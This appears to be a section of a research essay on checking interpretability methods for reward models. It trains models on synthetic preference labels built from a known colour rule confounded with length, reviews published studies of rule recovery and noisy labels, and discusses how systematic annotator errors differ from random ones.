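As described so far, the test would be too easy for anyone who can see the labels. Each unrelated property, such as ending with a question, would match close to 50% of 10,000 labels, while mentioning a colour would match about 80%. They could find the rule by counting matches, without looking inside the model. As in *Pando*, an interpretability method should get credit only for what it adds.

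The researchers can fix this by training some of the models on pairs in which the reply with a colour is also the longer one 95% of the time. "Longer" then matches 77% of the labels. Some models may learn length instead of colour, but a count of the labels would still point to colour. Only a method that is sensitive to the model itself can identify which rule each model learned.

| Method names | Edits show that the model rewards | Result |
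|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | Right about the labels and the model |
| Colour | Length | Right about the labels, wrong about the model |
| Length | Length | Wrong about the labels, right about the model |
| Length | Colour | Wrong about both |

With real preference labels, researchers can't tell these cases apart so easily, because they don't know the rule behind the labels. A written rule also makes a failure easier to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for simple patterns in RewardBench 2, a set of human preference data. The search found known biases, such as those towards length and formatting, although nobody had specified them in advance. But on one part of the data, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant. The paper acknowledges that this part may contain no simple pattern, or one that the method can't express. If the researchers had written the rule themselves,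 they would know which explanation was right.

Like *Pando*, the design can't test claims about circuits, because many different computations inside the network could detect a colour.

### Published versions

Several studies have carried out parts of this design. Findeis and colleagues wrote three rules for each of three small datasets, with ten pairs per rule, and asked a language model to infer the rules. The inferred rules often closely matched the original ones. A language model that followed them reproduced the labels better than one without them, except where the model already agreed with the original rules. Findeis and colleagues don't describe any random errors in these labels, and they explained the labels rather than a trained reward model.

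Other studies add errors to labels but don't try to recover a rule. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) converts the ratings in three real datasets into binary labels and reverses some of them. Its reference is the original label, and the reasons for that label remain unknown.

*ABC-Align* (2026) starts from a known rule, a weighted sum of 20 features, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. It describes about 30% of the pairs as ambiguous. But by its formula, the difference in reward between two options has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the noise should reverse only about 2.5% of the labels. Researchers who use such data should report how many labels changed.

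Methods that extract rules from real data can usually be checked only against the labels. *AutoRule* (2025) scores each rule by how often it agrees with what the paper calls the ground-truth label. In one of its two datasets, language models wrote those labels. Two rules that usually agree with each other, such as one favoring length and one favoring detail, would both score well.

The closest precedent is the film-review experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which a probe had to recover a known reward. They applied the reward directly, without turning it into preference labels or adding errors. The probe was more accurate on words the trained model wrote more often. This may be because the models never learned the ratings of rare words, rather than because of an error in the probe. Comparing how often each model wrote a word before and after training, the same kind of check as the edit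 to the red mug, would have helped to settle this.

### What random errors leave out

Real annotators don't make mistakes purely at random. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates people who compare short sequences of behaviour and make five kinds of error. They give more weight to the end of a sequence, choose inconsistently, make plain mistakes, skip some comparisons and call others a tie. Reward models trained on these labels differed substantially from those trained on error-free labels.

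Random reversals average out as the number of labels grows. With 10,000 labels, chance moves the share that follows the colour rule by less than half a percentage point in a typical run. A systematic error doesn't shrink with more labels. If annotators judge a reply mostly by its last sentence, a reward model trained on more labels will still learn to do the same, and it is unclear whether this habit is an error in the labels or part of what people prefer.

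Researchers could make the simulation more realistic by letting 60% of the simulated annotators prefer colours and 40% prefer short replies, or by adding a bias towards last sentences. A method would then have to recover several rules and identify who follows each. But these would still only be rules the researchers had thought to write. To learn whether the annotators in Community Alignment dislike sustainability or only irrelevant advice, someone would have to edit the replies and ask people to choose again.
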